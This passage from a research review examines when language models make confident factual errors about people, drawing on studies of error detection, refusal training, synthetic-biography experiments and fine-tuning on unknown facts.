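To see what the answers depended on, Cheang and colleagues corrupted the representation of the person's name or blocked its path to the end of the sentence. Both changes strongly affected correct answers and associated errors but had less effect on unassociated errors. This is a causal test, although part of the result follows from how they defined the two kinds of error.

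Associated errors fit the claim about confident errors better than unassociated errors do. Llama typically gave its answer about as high a probability when it made an associated error as when it was right, whereas unassociated errors usually had lower probabilities. The models had no instruction to decline, so these results concern confidence rather than willingness to answer.

Cheang and colleagues divided the people into low, middle and high bands by monthly page views. In the low band, 1% of Llama's responses were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the high band, 14% were associated errors, and unassociated errors were less common. Errors that resemble correct answers in confidence were therefore rarest for the most obscure people, which fits the claim and contradicts the rival view.

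The middle band is harder to interpret because Cheang and colleagues don't state the sizes of the bands. Associated errors made up 11.4% of all responses. If the bands were equal in size, these errors would have to make up about 19% of the middle band, more than in either of the others. The middle figure could be 14% or lower only if the low band contained less than about a fifth of the sentences. However, the researchers describe associated errors as becoming more common as popularity rises.

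Page views did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers (AUROC 0.48, about chance). Correct answers also became more common with popularity, so if associated errors had peaked in the middle, they would probably have concerned less popular people than correct answers did. The result therefore favours a continuing rise in associated errors over a middle peak, although they could still become less common among the most famous people in the high band.

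### Detecting associated errors and training models to refuse

Common error-detection methods mostly miss associated errors. The table shows how well five signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama-3-8B, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
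| Probe on the last token before the answer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Comparing sampled answers worked somewhat better than probability on associated errors, at 0.62, but like probability, it worked much better on unassociated errors than on associated ones, at 0.84. A system that withheld low-confidence answers would therefore mainly remove errors about obscure people.

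Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse, using 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and 1,000 that it had answered correctly. The model then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. This was about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors.

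If the first set of refusal rates applied equally at every level of popularity, wrong answers in the low band would fall from 95% of responses to about 18%. In the high band, associated errors alone would still make up about 10%. The high band would have more wrong answers than the low band if unassociated errors had originally made up more than 42% of its responses. Refusal training could therefore greatly reduce or even reverse the excess of errors about obscure people, without making the model much better at noticing errors about people it recognises.

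### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A model can also recognise a name, hold the requested fact and still answer wrongly. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, asked Llama-2-7B-chat about the same facts in different wordings. The model correctly named mathematics when completing a sentence about Isaac Barrow's expertise, but when asked for his professional field, it replied that the field was unclear.

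They translated the model's internal vectors into words at each layer to see whether the correct answer appeared along the way. In the layers where this happened most often, the correct answer ranked first in 31% of the failures and 78% of the successes. In most failures, then, the model seems not to retrieve the fact, though in some the correct answer appeared and later layers suppressed it.

Jiang and colleagues also sorted about 200 of these errors by hand into wrong entities, uncertain replies and irrelevant ones. Wrong entities made up 52% to 55% of the errors in each of four popularity groups, from under 10,000 page views a year to over a million. When the model erred, it was therefore no more likely to name a wrong entity instead of hedging at middling popularity than at high or low popularity. Each group had only about 50 errors, and the percentages are shares of errors, not of all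 questions asked.

Models can make such errors with high confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that models repeatedly answered correctly. They then asked the same questions with a different introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. In 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's confidence exceeded the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

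The threshold varied with the model and the measure of confidence. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors in the child's version had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Another introduction told the model that guessing was better than leaving an answer blank, which may have raised both the attempt rate and the number of errors.

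A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used steering to check whether the models had stored the facts. Steering can help a model use a fact it has stored but can't supply one it never learned. It reduced errors by up to 22% where earlier answers suggested that the model had stored the fact, and by less than 8% where they suggested that it hadn't. This supports the distinction, although most errors remained in both groups.

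A model can make errors of this kind even about entities it knows well. It must first have learned the fact, which is more likely for well-documented entities, so these errors could shift a peak in confident errors towards more familiar entities. The experiments selected questions by whether the model knew the answer rather than by popularity, and they changed the prompts to provoke mistakes. They show that a model can know a fact and still make a confident error about it, but they don't measure how often this happens with ordinary questions at any level of familiarity.

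## What do experiments that control exposure show?

Most of the evidence so far depends on estimates of what a model's training data contained. Researchers can avoid this by writing the training text themselves. They invent people, give each one a birthplace, a university and other attributes, and train a new model on their biographies. They then know exactly how often each person appeared in the training data, and anyone they left out is truly unseen.

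For a model trained on ordinary text, an invented name only approximates an unseen entity. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) searched The Pile, the only corpus used to train the Pythia models, for samples of real and invented entities. Depending on the kind of fact, the median invented entity occurred zero to two times, compared with 112 to 1,989 times for the median real entity.

### Biographies of an invented population

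Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models, most of them with 44 million parameters, on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts in random order (date of birth, place of birth, university, subject of study, employer and current city) and repeated the person's name in every sentence. The researchers tested the models on wordings they had not seen for that person, so the models couldn't succeed by memorising sentences. By the end of training, the models had been trained on about 32 biographies of each person.

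The facts were random, so a person's name gave no hint of their birthplace, whereas a name like "Tadeo Varnquist" might. But the first names and surnames came from lists of common names, so both were familiar even when the person was unseen.

Every biography also stated all six facts, so a person's name and birthplace became more familiar together. Nobody in this population was like Stan Coveleski in the earlier example, who had 200 mentions but only two statements of his birthplace. The model might still have recognised a name before it could recall the facts, if recognition takes fewer repetitions. But the experiment can't show what happens when a name is very familiar and the fact is almost absent.

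### From a plateau to recall

The models learned in three stages. They first learned which answers were possible, such as the 800 cities that could be a birthplace. Their performance then stopped improving for a while, at the level of a model that has learned the list of cities but nothing about any individual. Finally, they began to recall facts about particular people.

The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the size of the population. During the plateau, the models developed the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the answer. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the new model learned without a plateau.

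Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the final model does not retain facts from text it was trained on before the end of the plateau. If so, when two people have the same number of biographies in the training data, the model could still recall facts about one better than the other if one person's biographies appeared early in training and the other's appeared late.

### Confidence about people absent from training

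Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on 16,000 people who never appeared in the training text. For an unseen person, any of the 800 cities is equally likely to be correct, so a well-calibrated model would give each one a probability of 1/800. The expected loss on birthplaces shows how far a model departs from this:

$$L = -\frac{1}{800}\sum_{i=1}^{800}\ln q_i \;\ge\; \ln 800 \approx 6.7$$

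Here q is the probability the model gives to each city. The loss is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. If the model gave one city 50% and divided the rest evenly, it would be 50% confident in an answer with a 1 in 800 chance of being right, and the loss would rise to about 7.4.

The loss for unseen people rose above this kind of baseline shortly after the plateau, just as the models began to recall facts about the people they had seen. Overconfidence about unseen people thus developed along with knowledge of seen ones, without any later training that rewarded guessing. The models were still less confident about unseen people than about seen ones, with a lower average probability for the most likely token and more evenly spread probabilities.

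This partly supports the claim about moderately familiar entities, which requires models to be less confident about unseen ones. But by the end of training, the seen people were probably closer to famous than to moderately familiar. In a similar run with 83,000 people and about 25 biographies of each, the model got 98% of the facts right. The model would therefore have made few errors about seen people, while nearly all its answers about unseen people would have been wrong. The comparison suggests more confident errors about unseen people than about well-known ones, but it doesn't test moderately familiar people.

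Another run did include people the model had only partly learned. Zucchet and colleagues made 8,000 people appear eight times as often as the other 120,000, or about 89 biographies per person compared with 11. The model was confident and correct about the more frequent group but got only about half the facts right for the other.

Zucchet and colleagues don't report how confident the model was in its wrong answers about the second group. If 60% of those answers passed some confidence threshold, confident errors would make up 30% of all questions about these people. They would be more common than confident errors about unseen people only if fewer than 30% of the answers about unseen people passed the same threshold. This is possible because the model was less confident on average about unseen people in the main run, but an average doesn't show how many answers passed.

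### How many exposures a fact needs

The earlier *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much knowledge a model can store, using invented biographies whose facts can be counted in bits. A birth city chosen from 200 options, for example, counts as log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Models based on GPT-2 stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times.

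A model can learn a fact from fewer than 1,000 exposures. The figures describe how much a model can hold when the training text contains a great deal of knowledge relative to the model's size. The 83,000 people in Zucchet and colleagues' run amounted to only about 0.14 bits per parameter by a similar count, which helps to explain why about 25 biographies per person were enough.

How well a model learns a fact also depends on the rest of the training text. When seven-eighths of the text was "junk", the amount of useful knowledge stored after 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. After 1,000 exposures, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2. So a model could learn a fact well from 100 exposures in one corpus but barely learn it from 100 exposures in another.

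In later experiments, the transition to recall came after fewer exposures. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models trained on natural text with inserted biographies rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose across the exposure levels measured between about 10 and 100.

The same paper shows that standard measures can easily miss problems with rare facts. On synthetic data, training at 4-bit rather than 16-bit precision raised the loss by 0.67 to 0.85 for facts seen one to four times, but by at most 0.07 for those seen 32 times or more. The average increase was 0.32 when every fact counted equally, but 0.04 when facts were weighted by how often they appeared.

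Model size also affects the number of exposures needed, as in Merullo and colleagues' study. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models to match search queries with web pages rather than to answer questions about people. After 16 exposures to each pair, a model with 0.6 billion parameters ranked the right page first for 67.4% of its training pairs. A model with 14 billion parameters reached 64.3% after two exposures.

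A single exposure to a document can raise the likelihood a model assigns to it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) added documents to OLMo 2's training and compared each one with a similar document that was left out. After one exposure, the added document's likelihood rose more than its partner's in 85.4% of 4,832 pairs. The average effect was small, at 0.022 nats per token, or about a 2% increase in each token's probability.

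If names leave a similar trace, a model could start to recognise them well before it can recall facts about them. Confident errors could become more common between those two points, perhaps from one to a few dozen exposures in small models. But the OLMo 2 experiment measured the likelihood of whole documents, so it doesn't show that the model recognised any particular name.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

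Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change how a model answers even when it adds little knowledge. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S and questions built from Wikidata. Before fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time, they recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, and they used these to sort the questions into four grades.

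The last two columns of the table show the error rates of a model that they then fine-tuned only on unknown facts. They measured it first near its best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and again after 50 passes.

| Grade | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Wrong after brief fine-tuning | Wrong after long fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always right | 24% | 4.4% | 44.2% |
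| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes right | 23% | 47.1% | 63.4% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples ever right | 17% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 99.4% | 96.8% |

The model learned unknown facts slowly, and brief fine-tuning did little harm to its recall of highly known facts, which it had always answered correctly before. Once it had learned the unknown facts, it got nearly half of the questions about highly known facts wrong. A similar model fine-tuned only on highly known facts still got 98.4% of those questions right after 50 passes through the training data.

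Across all the mixtures of known and unknown facts they tried, Gekhman and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

The two N terms count the known and unknown examples that the model had learned, and |D| is the size of the fine-tuning set. Learning unknown examples that made up a tenth of the set lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on types of questions that were not in the fine-tuning data.

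The error rates are highest for unknown facts in both columns, with no peak in the middle. These models answered every question, which makes such a peak unlikely. The grades also describe how well the model recalls a fact, whereas the claim is about how familiar an entity is. A fact graded as unknown could be about someone the model has never seen or someone it recognises.

In another test, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown fine-tuning examples with "I don't know". After brief fine-tuning, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, compared with 57% without the replacement, while the share it answered correctly fell from 43% to 36%. The remaining errors could well be most common among facts graded maybe known or weakly known, but Gekhman and colleagues don't break them down by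 grade.

### Learned responses to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why such relabelling works. When a model can't learn the answer to an unfamiliar example, it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such examples usually look like. It then gives the same kind of response to other unfamiliar questions.

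In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA in three ways. They graded how unfamiliar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counting how many were wrong.

- With the correct answer attached to every example, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" attached to the unfamiliar examples, it declined more often as questions became less familiar.
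- With the same number of "I don't know" labels attached at random, it declined about equally often at every level.

The attempt rate therefore depended on both the number of labels and which examples had them. It fell for less familiar questions only after the second kind of fine-tuning, so the same base model could show a peak in confident errors at moderate familiarity, or no peak, depending on its fine-tuning.

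Kang and colleagues found a similar effect with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding or penalising its responses. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When declining also lost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, the model learned to decline instead. This second scoring rule is equivalent to the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a confidence threshold of 60%.

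These experiments also grade questions by whether the model knows the answer, so they don't show whether a model trained to decline would treat an unseen athlete differently from a familiar one whose birthplace it doesn't know. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, refusal training carried over poorly to wrong answers that drew on knowledge of the person, which suggests the two cases can differ.

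### Test people seen 5 to 50 times

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the dataset Biography-Reasoning in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 1,000. For comparison, they replaced all the fine-tuning questions about one type of fact with questions about people the model had not seen.

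| Type of fact made unknown | Accuracy with all facts known | Accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 55% | 25% |
| Death year | 65% | 32% |
| Subject of study | 52% | 24% |
| University | 44% | 18% |

Accuracy on the other types fell only slightly, probably because the model was still being trained on them with known people. Accuracy on a separate set of real-world questions fell from 20% to between 14% and 18%. Unknown facts also did more harm when the fine-tuning data contained no known facts of the same type, so even a small batch of examples about, say, universities can be quite damaging if the model couldn't already answer any of them.

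Dang and colleagues attribute the errors to weaker attention to the person's name. When they added a penalty that kept the model's attention outputs close to their original values, accuracy fell less on the affected type of fact. Zucchet and colleagues, by contrast, found that attention stayed stable during fine-tuning on new people and concluded that the new facts were overwriting stored ones. They saw similar forgetting in a small network with no attention.

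The two studies used different models and training formats, so both explanations could be right. Weaker attention to names might also make a model treat familiar and unfamiliar names more alike, which would reduce any difference in how readily it answers questions about them, but neither study tested this.

Dang and colleagues divided the people in their test into ten equal groups and showed the model 5 rewritten biographies of each person in the first group, 10 in the second, and so on up to 50. This range of exposure is well suited to testing the claim about moderate familiarity, but they reported accuracy for the groups combined and did not measure confidence or abstention.

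### Abstention, accuracy and confidence together

We found no experiment that measures attempt rate, accuracy and confidence in one model at zero, low, medium and high exposure. Zucchet and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence for seen and unseen people, but they did not train their models to decline to answer.

Among studies of abstention, *It's All Training* (2026) comes closest to controlling exposure. It trained a model entirely on synthetic text and tested it on 600 Wikipedia entities that were not used as topics for generating that text. A search of the training text found that 302 of their titles never appeared, while the other 298 appeared a median of 114 times. Counting alternative names reduced the number of absent entities to 240, so an entity that researchers hold out may still appear in the training text.

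Another model labelled each response as an attempt or an abstention, and the researchers checked the claims in the attempts against the Wikipedia article. Errors about unseen entities can therefore be compared with errors about entities in the training text. But dividing titles into present and absent doesn't put moderately familiar entities in a separate group, and title counts don't show how often the text stated each fact.

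A full test could start from Zucchet and colleagues' biographies. Researchers would vary how often each name appears and, separately, how often the text gives that person's birthplace. They would then use questions about one group of people to teach the model to decline to answer, and test it with questions about others, including some it had never seen. They would need to report confident errors as a share of all questions at each level of exposure.

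### From small models to large ones

Some of these findings hold across a range of model sizes. Zucchet and colleagues saw the same three stages in models with up to about 400 million parameters and in one with a different architecture. Dang and colleagues repeated their main experiments on larger models, including one with 32 billion parameters, and report that the results supported their conclusions. The exact exposure counts are less likely to apply to other models, because they depend on a model's size and on how much else it has to learn.

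Results for unseen people may be the least likely to carry over to large chatbots. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), leading models almost always refused to answer or didn't claim recognition when asked about invented people and works, while smaller open models were more likely to make things up. The main test used only 41 invented names, and *HalluLens* found that how often models accept invented names as real can vary widely with the kind of name. Still, results from a small model that was never trained to decline questions could greatly overstate how often a large chatbot makes confident errors about unseen entities.

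Large chatbots may also be more confident in the errors they do make. Zucchet and colleagues measured confidence before any post-training. In the models that Huang and colleagues studied, post-training greatly increased the number of near-certain errors. None of these experiments tested whether that increase is larger for people who appear a few times in a model's training data than for people who never appear in it.
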